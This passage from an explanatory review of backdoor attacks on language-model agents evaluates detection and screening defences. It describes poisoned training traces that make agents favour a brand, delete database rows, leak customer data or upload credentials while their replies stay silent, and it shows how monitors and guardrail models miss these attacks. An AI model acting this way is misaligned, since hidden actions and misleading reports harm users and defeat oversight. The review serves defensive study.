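In the first formula, $f_i(x)$ is the representation of the input at layer $i$, and $c_i^{\,j}$ is the average representation of clean examples with label $j$, such as "positive". The matrix $\Sigma_i$ measures how much clean examples vary in each direction, so a variation adds more to the distance if it is rare among clean examples. In the second formula, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of this distance for a separate set of clean examples, and they are used to put the distances from different layers on a common scale. DAN takes the largest value across layers, because different attacks show up in different layers, and flags the input if this score exceeds a threshold.

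DAN worked well on classifiers that used BERT, a small language model from 2018. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of clean examples and found that DAN missed, on average, 0.5% of poisoned inputs on one set of film reviews, 3.1% on another and 9.5% on a set of Twitter posts.

For the shopping agents, Yang and colleagues applied DAN to the agent's thoughts, representing each thought either by its last token (a token is a word or part of a word) or by the average over all its tokens. They used the same 5% threshold and gave DAN no information about when the trigger appeared. When the trigger was in the request, DAN missed 95% of poisoned samples using the last token and 96% using the average. When the trigger was in an observation, DAN missed every poisoned sample with both methods.

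Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 sessions, 10 of which trigger the backdoor, and DAN gives one verdict per session. It would flag about 50 of the 990 harmless sessions. With a request trigger, it catches 4% or 5% of the triggered sessions, which is less than half a session on average, so it would catch none of the ten in most batches of 1,000. With an observation trigger, it never catches any. Staff would have about 50 alerts to investigate, nearly all of them false. Checking a random 5% of sessions would work equally well against the request trigger and better against the observation trigger. If DAN had performed as well as it did on the easiest classifier, staff would have had about 60 alerts, including all ten triggered sessions.

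DAN's scores partly separated poisoned samples from clean ones. Given one of each, DAN gave the poisoned sample the higher score about 74% of the time for request triggers and 62% to 65% of the time for observation triggers, compared with 50% for guessing. But a usable threshold has to be higher than the scores of almost all clean samples, and poisoned samples rarely scored high enough to pass it.

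Most of DAN's failure must have a cause other than not knowing when the attack will come. Even when Yang and colleagues specified which thought came straight after a request trigger, DAN missed 83% or 91% of the poisoned samples, depending on how they represented the thought. At those rates, it would catch one or two of the ten triggered sessions. For observation triggers, the extra information made no difference at this threshold.

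Yang and colleagues point to the range of things an agent can write. The clean examples for a film-review classifier form two fairly compact groups, but an agent's thoughts may concern any product, page or next step. Clean thoughts are therefore likely to be widely spread, and a thought about Adidas is not unusual among them.

The harmful part of a long thought may also be only a brand name. When DAN averages over 60 tokens, a change to one token shifts the average by only a sixtieth of that change. Later tokens may carry some trace of the brand name, so the real dilution may be smaller, but it helps explain why a method that works on a one-word verdict can fail on a paragraph. Yang and colleagues expect the changed intermediate step to be even harder to detect, although they did not test DAN on it.

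### When customers set off the backdoor themselves

Someone who plants a backdoor in a spam filter has to put the trigger in their own emails, and the main victim is the company running the filter. With the sneaker backdoor, the victims are the customers who unknowingly set it off and then pay for a worse pair of shoes. (Adidas had no part in the attack; the researchers used its name as an example.)

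An everyday trigger also defeats defences meant to remove it from the request. Li and Liang had an agent rephrase each shopping request before acting on it, to try to remove the trigger. The backdoor still worked in 84% to 98% of the sneaker tasks, because a rephrased request for sneakers must still mention sneakers. They also examined ONION, a filter that looks for words that do not fit their sentence. It ranked a meaningless marker from older research as the most suspicious word, whereas everyday triggers ranked about twentieth on average.

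A rare trigger is hard for testers to find, though the behaviour it causes may be obvious. But anyone who tests a shopping agent on a few hundred varied requests is likely to include some for sneakers, and so set off this backdoor by accident. The hard part is recognising that something has gone wrong, because a pair of Adidas sneakers is a reasonable response to such a request. The $690 pair that the agent of Muhamed and colleagues bought regardless of budget would be much easier to spot.

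The bias is easier to see across many purchases than in one. A shop could compare the brands its agent buys with the brands a trusted agent buys for the same requests. A rise from 9% to 78% would be obvious within a few dozen sales. But the agent with five poisoned traces and an observation trigger bought Adidas in 17% of the tests, and a rise from 9% to 17% over 100 purchases could easily be chance. The shop would also need an agent it trusts, and would have to check sneakers separately from its other products.

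Yang and colleagues advise developers to check the quality and toxicity of training traces before using them. This is sensible, but it would probably not have caught their own attack. They selected poisoned traces with a reward above 0.6, so each one recorded a fairly successful purchase with nothing toxic in it. Counting brands across the dataset would have revealed more, since 50 of the 401 shopping traces ended with the same brand of sneaker. But even a count would show very little if an attack needed only two traces.

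Li and Liang's own method, which checks the agent's behaviour against the request, missed 10% to 48% of attacks on the same sneaker task, far fewer than DAN did. But it also flagged 12% to 24% of harmless tasks. They acknowledge that a biased choice of brand is still hard to detect, because the agent still buys sneakers, as the customer asked.

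## An agent that checks its own actions for a backdoor

Unlike DAN, ReAgent, which Li and Liang published in June 2025, looks for a mismatch between what the user requested and what the agent did. If an agent is told to change some salaries and also deletes the employees' records, anyone reading the trace can see the problem, even if the model's internal activity looks normal. ReAgent was among the first defences made for agents. It requires no retraining, no knowledge of the trigger and no access to the model's parameters. However, it uses the agent's own model to do the checking, and that model may have the backdoor.

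### The step check and the request check

ReAgent makes two comparisons. After each thought and action, the step check prompts the model to judge whether the action does anything the thought does not account for. Once the task is over, the request check prompts the model to infer the user's request from the agent's thoughts and compare it with the real request.

Let $t_i$ and $a_i$ be the thought and action of step $i$, $q$ the user's request, and $M$ the agent's own model. The reconstructed request is $q' = M(t_1,\dots,t_n)$. If $\kappa$ is 1 when the model judges two texts consistent and 0 when it does not, ReAgent raises an alert when

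$$\kappa_{\text{step}}(t_i, a_i) = 0 \ \text{ for some step } i, \quad\text{or}\quad \kappa_{\text{request}}(q, q') = 0.$$

The instructions for each check include a few worked examples from the same kind of task and require the model to explain its verdict. In one comparison, requiring explanations reduced false alarms from 38% to 6% and missed attacks from 14% to 10%. Li and Liang also tried replacing the model's verdict with standard measures of text similarity. These worked poorly because a request for sneakers and a request for Adidas sneakers differ by one word and score as nearly identical.

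### A salary change followed by a deletion

In one database task, the user asks the agent to update an employee table so that every full-time member of the sales department has a salary of 50,000. The word "update" triggers the backdoor, which makes the agent delete the rows it has just changed.

The agent's thought describes only the salary change, but its action contains two database commands, one that sets the salaries and one that deletes the same employees' records. The step check compares the thought with the action and flags the second command as suspicious because the thought does not account for the deletion. The agent then finishes by reporting that the update succeeded.

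The request check now reconstructs the request as an instruction to update the salaries and then delete those employees. The user never asked for a deletion, so ReAgent reports it a second time. (The model's explanation wrongly states that the two requests are consistent, but it still lists the deletion as suspicious.)

Neither of the agent's thoughts mentions a deletion, so the model could not have reconstructed one from them alone. The formula gives the model only the thoughts, but the instructions that Li and Liang print also tell it to use the database commands, which would explain how it reconstructed the deletion. If it had used only the thoughts, the request check would probably have passed this trace.

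The timing of the two checks also affects how much they protect. A company could run the step check before a command runs, and so prevent the deletion. The request check comes after the task is complete, when the rows are already gone. Li and Liang still count an alert at that point as a detection, but the company would need a backup to recover the data.

### How many attacks ReAgent missed

Li and Liang tested ReAgent on agents that manage files in an operating system, work with databases, or shop in WebShop. They poisoned half the training data for each task, far more than Yang and colleagues had, to test the defence against a strong backdoor. They also added 2,000 ordinary conversations to keep the agents from becoming too specialised. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

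Each backdoor came in two versions. In one, only the action was malicious, as in the salary example. In the other, the thought also contained the malicious plan. The table shows the share of attacks that ReAgent missed, followed by the share of harmless tasks it flagged.

| Task | Model | Malicious action only: missed / false alarms | Malicious thought and action: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
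| Operating system | GPT-3.5 | 44% / 5% | 24% / 5% |
| | Mistral-7B | 47% / 6% | 30% / 4% |
| | Llama3-8B | 24% / 3% | 28% / 4% |
| Database | GPT-3.5 | 2% / 10% | 4% / 8% |
| | Mistral-7B | 14% / 5% | 6% / 7% |
| | Llama3-8B | 33% / 8% | 10% / 6% |
| Shopping | GPT-3.5 | 10% / 12% | 12% / 17% |
| | Mistral-7B | 21% / 17% | 16% / 24% |
| | Llama3-8B | 48% / 22% | 37% / 16% |

ReAgent did best on the database task. With GPT-3.5 and a malicious thought, it missed 4% of attacks, while the two other defences that Li and Liang could apply to that model missed 92% and 98%. When Li and Liang ran each check separately, the request check worked better against malicious thoughts. Much of the 4% result therefore seems to depend on alerts that arrive after the deletion.

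The shopping results are much weaker. With Llama3-8B, ReAgent missed 37% to 48% of attacks and flagged 16% to 22% of harmless purchases. Some of the false alarms came from small differences in wording. For example, the model might reconstruct "below $40.00" as "within my price range" and then treat the two as different requests.

Even the database result would be hard to use if attacks were rare. If 10 tasks in 10,000 triggered the backdoor, staff would receive about 800 false alerts and nine or ten real ones. The written explanations would help staff dismiss the false alerts faster, but someone would still have to read each explanation.

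The agents in these tests also failed at most of their tasks. They completed 10% to 32% of the operating-system tasks and 17% to 40% of the database tasks. Li and Liang repeated the operating-system test with GPT-4o, a stronger model, and ReAgent missed 12% of attacks with 6% false alarms, compared with 24% or 44% missed with GPT-3.5. A better model seems to make a better checker, although one model on one task is weak evidence. The stronger model also helped a rival method, SelfCheckGPT, which missed 23% of attacks with GPT-4o, down from at least 64% with GPT-3.5.

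### Why older defences failed against everyday words

SelfCheckGPT has the agent answer several times and looks for disagreement. It is meant to catch invented facts, which tend to vary between attempts. A reliable backdoor produces the same malicious action every time, so the answers agree. This probably explains why the method missed 82% to 94% of attacks on the database and shopping tasks.

Rephrasing the request worked no better against "update" than against "sneakers", and missed 97% to 99% of the database attacks. Pruning deletes parts of the model in the hope of removing the backdoor. Li and Liang deleted the 20% of parameters closest to zero and still missed 69% to 99% of attacks. They explain that it is hard to remove the parts responsible for the backdoor without damaging the agent's normal work. Parameters near zero also have little influence on what a model does, so deleting them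 was perhaps unlikely to remove a behaviour taught by half of the training data. Pruning was impossible on GPT-3.5 because its parameters are not public.

Further training on clean data did little better. Li and Liang fine-tuned the backdoored Llama3-8B database agent on up to 3,000 general chat conversations, and the backdoor still worked at least 93% of the time. Few of these conversations would have shown the agent updating a table properly, so retraining on clean examples of that task might still remove the backdoor.

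ONION, the filter that looks for odd words, relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $n$ words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, perplexity and ONION's suspicion score for word $i$ are

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(w_k \mid w_{<k})\Bigr), \qquad s_i = \text{PPL}(x) - \text{PPL}(x \text{ without } w_i).$$

Chen and colleagues explain that inserting a meaningless word into a sentence sharply raises its perplexity, so deleting that word causes a large drop. Deleting "sneakers" from a request for black sneakers in size 10 does not cause such a drop, because the word belongs there.

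*AutoBackdoor* (2025), which uses an agent to write natural-sounding poisoned examples for language models, reports the same difficulty with triggers that fit their context. None of the removal methods it tests fully suppressed the attack.

### The attacker's dilemma

Li and Liang argue that a backdoor that avoids one of their two checks is exposed to the other. If the backdoor affects only the action, the action doesn't fit the thought, and the step check can catch it. If the attacker makes the thought match, the malicious plan becomes part of the agent's reasoning and shows up in the reconstructed request. Their results partly support this. The step check worked better against backdoors that affected only the action, the request check worked better against malicious thoughts, and using both generally worked better than using either alone.

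A thought can match a malicious action without conflicting with the request, because it can present the action as part of the job. The dilemma assumes this cannot happen. *TraceGuard* (Guo, Shi et al., 2026) describes an imaginary compliance agent that decides to reject an applicant because of a protected characteristic, then falsely claims that the applicant lacks a qualification to justify the decision. The rejection fits the stated reason, and both fit a request to assess the applicant. Exposing the lie would require checking the stated reason against the application itself, which ReAgent does not do.

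ReAgent also depends on the agent's words being a fair guide to its actions. Two experiments from 2026 give reasons to doubt this. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) poisoned models that control a small robot car. When they poisoned only the stage at which the model writes its plan in ordinary language, the trigger made the plan malicious, but the model usually still issued the command the user wanted.

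Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found the opposite. Their backdoored command-line agents uploaded the user's credentials while doing the requested work, and none of their replies mentioned the upload in the main test. The original model, shown the same upload in its context, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. The researchers had made the poisoned examples by adding the upload to normal conversations, so the agents learned from replies that did not mention it, without being rewarded for keeping quiet.

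A step check might still catch such an upload if the model judges its own action honestly. Li and Liang assume that a backdoored model keeps its general ability to analyse text, since nobody would adopt an agent that lacked it. This was mostly true in their experiments, but their poisoned traces taught the agents to delete files or rows, not to justify the deletions afterwards. The checker also reads text that can contain the trigger, so a backdoor could in principle affect the verdict as well as the action. Li and Liang did not test a model poisoned to do both. Pallakonda and colleagues did not ask their agents directly about the upload, so it is unclear whether the agents would also fail to mention it when questioned by a checker.

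### Malicious actions that fit the request

ReAgent has trouble detecting a biased choice of brand, as Li and Liang acknowledge. Recognising the bias would require knowing what a clean agent would have bought.

ReAgent still caught about 90% of the shopping attacks with GPT-3.5, and its worked example suggests why. The agent's first thought mentions Adidas, so the reconstructed request asks for Adidas sneakers, and ReAgent reports the brand as something the user never specified. But the shopper had asked for Stan Smith sneakers, which Adidas makes, so a clean agent should have bought Adidas too. The agent did have a backdoor, but buying Adidas was not evidence of it. Checking for unrequested details this way will also flag clean agents that name the product they have chosen, which may be one reason for the high false-alarm rates on shopping.

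A learned preference can also affect an agent's advice when there is no tool call to inspect. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, gave Qwen3-8B a backdoor that made it consult an attacker's server during later training. The server returned correct answers and a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, and training rewarded the model for replies that contained both. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68%, even when the model did not contact the server, and every such answer fits the question. The same attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the recommendation.

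### Watching the model's confidence

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of self-judgement by ignoring what the text means and measuring the model's confidence instead. The paper reports that a backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen sentence with unusually steady confidence, which it calls "sequence lock". At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary text, the top probability drops regularly, at points where several continuations are plausible. A sentence that the model has memorised has few such points.

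If $p_k$ is the probability of the most likely token at position $k$, ConfGuard stops the output when

$$p_k > 0.99 \quad \text{for 10 consecutive tokens.}$$

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to repetition. If 10% of 10,000 training examples end in the attacker's sentence, three passes through the data train the model on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times.

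On Llama-3.1-8B, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of triggered outputs across three sets of questions and conversations, with average false positive rates between 1.7% and 7.8%. It added almost no delay. ONION caught an average of 4% to 20% in the same tests. ConfGuard's false positive rate was higher on some other models, averaging 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions.

These tests did not involve agents, and the attacker's output was always a fixed sentence or command. A brand name is only a few tokens long, so choosing Adidas would not by itself produce ten confident tokens in a row. The deletion in the salary example is longer, but its wording changes with the table and the request. Some agent attacks also involve much less repetition. Yang and colleagues used 50 poisoned shopping traces, which were not identical, and used each three times in training, for a total of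 150 exposures. Agents also write a lot of predictable text, such as column names and the fixed format of a tool call, which could set off false alarms. *BackdoorAgent* reports that a related signal, which compares token probabilities with those of a reference model, did not carry over directly to agents.

### Giving the check to another model

A separate model can check the agent's actions, since a compromised model may misjudge its own. Xie and Wei-Kocsis adapted ReAgent in this way for their robot car. A second model, Llama-3-8B, compared each proposed command with the user's instruction and blocked the command if they did not match. It did not see the first model's reasoning, so it could not be misled by it. The share of triggered instructions that made the car turn the wrong way fell from 83% to about 20%, with little effect on normal commands. The delay rose from under one second to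 eight or nine seconds. The remaining 20% is disappointing because every malicious command in this test plainly contradicted the instruction.

Pallakonda and colleagues reduced the delay by using two models. A small classifier, with 66 million parameters, screens every tool call in about four milliseconds. It sends the most suspicious calls to a larger model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. On about 10,000 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of harmless calls. With Qwen3.5-2B as the larger model, the pair still caught every upload and flagged only 1.73% of harmless calls, with an average delay of half a second per call. The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B in that role let through two uploads that the classifier had caught, so the defence depends on a capable second model.

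The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than the false-alarm rate, because all the malicious calls carried the same upload command, while the harmless calls included thousands of different commands. The false-alarm rate is per call, so if errors are independent, a harmless task with five calls has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, similar to ReAgent's rate on the database task with GPT-3.5.

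A separate judge can also compare each call with a plan made before the agent starts work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that makes this plan from the user's request and sends any call outside it to a reasoning model. That model does not see what the tools returned, so text planted in a web page cannot reach it directly. It overturned none of the 226 to 242 correct alerts on harmful calls, but the system still flagged 21.1% of harmless tasks. The system was tested on prompt injection, and it would miss a backdoored call that stayed within the plan.

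Guo and colleagues give a separate model the agent's reasoning as well, but treat that reasoning as untrusted. Their verifier labels each step as supported or unsupported by the steps before it. On problems in arithmetic, common sense and symbolic logic, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained for this task scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 on a strict measure that requires every step's label to be right. A 20-billion-parameter model without that training scored between 32 and 42. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much stronger commercial model, scored above 99 with instructions alone, so special training may matter less for companies that can send their agents' traces to an outside provider. *Critical-CoT* (2026) retrains the protected model itself to recognise malicious reasoning, rather than using a separate verifier.

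A strong judge still has to be told what kind of behaviour to look for. Lai and colleagues had Claude Haiku review a sample of transcripts from the training of a backdoored model that was sending users' questions to an attacker's server. Even with the best of several sets of instructions, only one of its 22 alerts was correct, a precision of 4.5%. The calls to the server looked like ordinary tool use and returned useful answers. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer told to look for unusual tool calls would probably have found them.

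## Retail and web agents trained on poisoned records

Checking every tool call takes time and raises false alarms, so a developer would prefer to keep backdoors out of an agent in the first place. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues tested how hard this is by planting backdoors in retail-service and web agents through three routes. Neither guardrail models (separate models that label text or actions as safe or unsafe) nor a detector that examines the agent's parameters was a reliable defence.

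The retail agent worked in tau-bench, a simulated shop where agents look up accounts and change orders for simulated customers. The web agent worked in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In the main tests, the retail agent's malicious action was to leak the customer's personal details to an outside server, and the web agent's was to leak a description of what the user wanted done. Both agents could then continue with the task.

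### Three routes to the same leak

In the first route, a dishonest supplier poisons the training traces. For the retail agent, Boisvert and colleagues had the large open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B serve customers played by GPT-4o, and kept about 4,000 samples from successful tasks. In the poisoned samples, an ordinary account lookup returns a record containing the trigger, an extra line of harmless-looking text. The agent's next action sends the customer's details to the attacker. In one example, after sending the details, the agent swaps the customer's 1,000-piece jigsaw for a 500-piece one, and its closing message describes only the swap.

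For the web agent, they started with a public dataset of about 45,000 training samples, each pairing a web page with the agent's next action. They copied some samples, added a hidden element to the page in each copy and replaced the action with the leak. A person viewing the page would not see the element, but the agent reads a text version of the page that includes it.

In the second route, the base model already has a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took agents they had poisoned by the first route and fine-tuned them on clean data, as a developer might after unknowingly downloading a poisoned model.

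In the third route, the attacker misleads the teacher model that collects the traces. In the retail version, the attacker controls one of the shop's tools and adds instructions to its results. In the web version, the attacker hides the instructions in a page.

The web traces had to pass two checks before training. In the collection method, hundreds of agents explore websites. A second model periodically writes down the goal each agent seems to be pursuing, and a third scores how well the trace fits that goal. Only high-scoring traces enter the dataset. Poisoned traces still made up 2.3% of the data, probably because both checks concern whether a trace makes sense, and a trace containing a leak can still make sense.

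This third attack resembles prompt injection because the trigger is the injected instruction itself. To separate the two, Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the smaller agent followed the same instruction without the poisoned training. It did so in 17% of retail tests and 41% of web tests, compared with 100% and 92% after poisoned training. A filter could still look for the instruction while the agent is running.

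An attacker can also compromise a teacher model before it collects any data. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a backdoored teacher and waits for others to use it. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback while the student learns, so the attacker doesn't need to control the student's training.

### How many poisoned traces are enough

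In the retail tests, 40 poisoned traces had no effect, and 80 caused a leak in 1% of triggered tasks. With 100 poisoned traces, or 2.5% of the data, the agent leaked in 97% of triggered tasks. The attack on the web agent needed more poisoned samples. It first succeeded with 225, and with 454, about 1% of the data, it succeeded 99% of the time.

Because the threshold is so sharp, partial cleaning is risky. If a retail dataset contained 200 poisoned traces, the attack would still work almost every time after half were removed, but would not work at all after four-fifths were removed.

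But a developer cannot rely on these thresholds elsewhere. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of a command-line agent with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No version reached that rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. By contrast, Muhamed and colleagues needed only two well-chosen traces to bias a shopping agent.

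Near the threshold, the attack's success also depended on chance. In one of the settings that Pallakonda and colleagues ran four times, changing only the random seed, the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training data, was nearly identical in all four runs, so a developer watching it would have had no warning.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned retail traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Boisvert and colleagues did not test larger models, and both benchmarks are simulations, so the exact thresholds may not hold for the biggest commercial models or for a real shop's data.

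The backdoor also carried over from retail to airline tasks. After training on retail traces, 5% of them poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82% of triggered airline tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter agent in only 1%. A company that screens its retail data carelessly may therefore pass a backdoor on to an airline that reuses the model.

In web tests with 5% poisoned data, a natural-sounding trigger passage worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random-looking string of about the same length. Attackers therefore have a reason to choose triggers that blend in, besides avoiding filters.

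### Better scores with the backdoor inside

A developer who tested a poisoned agent would probably be pleased with its performance. The original 7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of the retail tasks, and its poisoned versions completed between 35% and 39%. On the web tasks, one poisoned model completed 17%, up from less than 1% before fine-tuning.

These gains came from the fine-tuning, not the poison. The same retail model completed 42% of tasks after training on clean traces alone, slightly more than the poisoned versions, though chance could explain much of the gap. Even if the gap is real, someone who downloads a finished agent rarely has a clean version to compare it with.

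The leak goes unnoticed because it does not interfere with the agent's task. Boisvert and colleagues trained a web agent to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data. That attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, so ordinary performance monitoring could catch the backdoor.

Further training on clean data did not remove the leak. Boisvert and colleagues trained the retail agent on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, 70 from the airline tasks and the rest general examples of tool use. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. They trained the web agent on the original dataset with every poisoned sample removed, and the backdoor still worked every time.

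This was a hard test for clean training. Half of the retail agent's original data and a quarter of the web agent's had been poisoned. When the retail agent was fully retrained, the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, was a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. The backdoor also survived a second version that used the higher rate but trained only a small set of added parameters.

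Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded a poisoned retail agent for completing 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to about 45%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never leaked anything during training. Even if it had, a reward based only on the outcome would not have penalised a leak that left the customer's order correct.

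Backdoors do not always last this well. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined many agent backdoors and found that after later fine-tuning, some disappeared, some partly survived and others persisted. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor from poisoned pretraining text can survive all the later stages of an agent's training. Developers therefore cannot assume that routine fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, though retraining designed to remove it might still work.

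### Screening the traces before training

Since later training is unreliable, a developer might try to remove poisoned traces at the start. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models for this purpose. The table shows the share of poisoned examples each model flagged, then the share of harmless examples it flagged.

| Guardrail model | Supplier's data, web | Supplier's data, retail | Misled teacher, web | Misled teacher, retail |
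|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

On the supplier's data, no model caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most but was more likely to flag a harmless example than a poisoned one. Retail traces are full of addresses and card numbers, and the model reacted to those whether or not anyone was stealing them.

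Traces from a misled teacher contain the attacker's instruction in plain text, which should make them easier to catch. AprielGuard caught 69% of these traces on the web, with no false alarms, but Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. Boisvert and colleagues think the instruction also misled these two guardrail models into passing the text they were supposed to judge.

Even AprielGuard's result would not have been good enough. If a dataset contains $n$ poisoned traces and the screen has a true positive rate of TPR, the number left is

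$$n_{\text{left}} = n\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

The misled teacher had produced 1,242 poisoned web traces. At a true positive rate of 69.3%, the screen would leave about 381 of them (Boisvert and colleagues give 372). That is well above the 225 at which the web attack began to work, though below the 454 at which it was almost perfect. To leave fewer than 225, the screen would have to catch at least 82%.

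For the retail agent, the best screen would remove 42 of 200 poisoned traces. The remaining 158 would still exceed the 100 that were enough for a 97% success rate. The screen would also discard half of the harmless traces. These calculations use thresholds from the supplier attack, which had a different trigger, so the true thresholds could be higher or lower.

An attacker who expects the screen can also plant more poisoned traces. For 454 poisoned web traces to remain after AprielGuard's screening, the attacker would need to plant about 1,480, roughly three times as many. The extra work may deter someone who has to mislead a teacher page by page, but it would hardly trouble a supplier who writes the whole dataset.

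### Filters that look for unusual examples

Results from ordinary language models suggest that filtering out statistically unusual examples may not work better than using guardrail models, which look for harmful content. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on poisoned data offered as a way to improve benchmark scores. At a false positive rate below 5%, the filter caught 2.8% of poisoned examples on one task and none on two others. The poisoned examples were less surprising than the clean ones. On one set of social-media posts, their median perplexity was 59, compared with 233 for the real posts.

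In that test, a filter that flagged unusually smooth text would have done far better. But an attacker who knew about the filter could write rougher examples, and the filter would also discard much of the tidy, model-written text that developers now train on.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. Most versions of the filters it tested found none of the 100. A language model told to judge each example's quality, safety and respect for privacy also had little success, because the poisoned examples looked like normal questions and answers.

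*GradSentry* (2026) examines the effect each training example would have on the model rather than the example's content. It calculates the example's gradient, the change to the parameters that would make the model fit that example better. For clean examples, most of this change lies in a few directions, while for poisoned ones it is spread more evenly. GradSentry removes examples with an unusually even spread, and reports that this works across several attacks and even on small datasets. It needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded the finished model.

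Some poisoned data may escape any filter that checks examples individually. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to admire a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable liking for it. Models trained on the remaining answers still developed the preference, and the researchers could also make it depend on a secret trigger.

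Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, GPT-5.1-mini filtered the examples after receiving a full explanation of the attack and its target. In another, it paraphrased every answer. They did not test agents, and in most of their experiments the whole dataset was poisoned, an unusually generous assumption for the attacker. But if the method carried over to shopping agents, traces could teach a preference for a brand without naming it, and counting brand mentions in the dataset would not reveal the attack.

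### Checking the finished agent

Boisvert and colleagues also used two guardrail systems, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, to inspect what the agent read and did during a task. Either system could end the task if it detected something suspicious. On the most heavily poisoned retail agent, the attack success rate stayed at 100% with both. On the web agent, it fell from 100% to 94% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian. The two systems rarely interrupted harmless work because they rarely intervened at all.

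The parameter-based detector came from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). It is meant to reveal what fine-tuning has added to a model when the training data is unavailable. It first subtracts the original model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned model, then splits the difference into directions of change:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

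$W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the parameter matrices of the fine-tuned and original models. Each term in the sum is one direction of change, given by the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$, with size $\sigma_k$. The detector keeps only the directions with the largest $\sigma_k$, since a behaviour learned in fine-tuning should show up there. It then runs clean tasks through the model, records how strongly the model's internal activity lines up with each direction, and flags any later task whose values fall outside the range seen on clean tasks.

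The detector caught every attack but also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the clean examples used to set the normal range. For the retail benchmark, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, so a harmless request to an airline looked abnormal. For the web agent, they used 10,000 traces from another dataset collected on the same simulated websites, but these were still not similar enough. Better examples might make the method usable, but a shop would need to replace them whenever its products or its customers' requests changed.

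Boisvert and colleagues also print instructions for a language model acting as a security judge, with one version for each benchmark. The web version tells the judge to look for attempts to send data out. The retail version mentions only injected instructions and harmful or insecure commands, although the attack on the retail agent was a data leak.

### When the same tool call is service or theft

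Adding data leaks to the retail instructions would not solve the whole problem, because the same tool call with the same data can be legitimate or a leak, depending on what the customer asked for. For example, a shop's agent may need to send a customer's name and address to an outside server to have a courier collect a return, but doing so is a leak if the customer only wanted a smaller jigsaw.

If the shop makes 1,000 such calls for couriers and 10 for an attacker, a detector that checks only the tool's name and the kind of data has to flag all 1,010 or none. If it flags them all, fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. A list of approved courier addresses would help, but the agent in *Malice in Agentland* could send data to any address.

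Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defence must consider the user's goal and the whole history of the task. Evidence from Pallakonda and colleagues supports this, since false alarms fell sharply when they used a second model to read the conversation.

Even with access to the context, a guardrail can misjudge a tool call. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a guardrail model to read the task so far and check each tool call before it runs. About a quarter of its false alarms were cases where something suspicious had appeared but the agent had handled it safely. Among the threats it missed, the most common failure was not recognising malicious intent, at 20%. Misjudged permissions and dangers that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%. The model sometimes gave too much weight to a sensitive-sounding tool and too little to whether the user had authorised its use.

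### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which mixing clean data with suspect data made a backdoor appear, although developers commonly assume that plenty of clean data makes suspect data safer.

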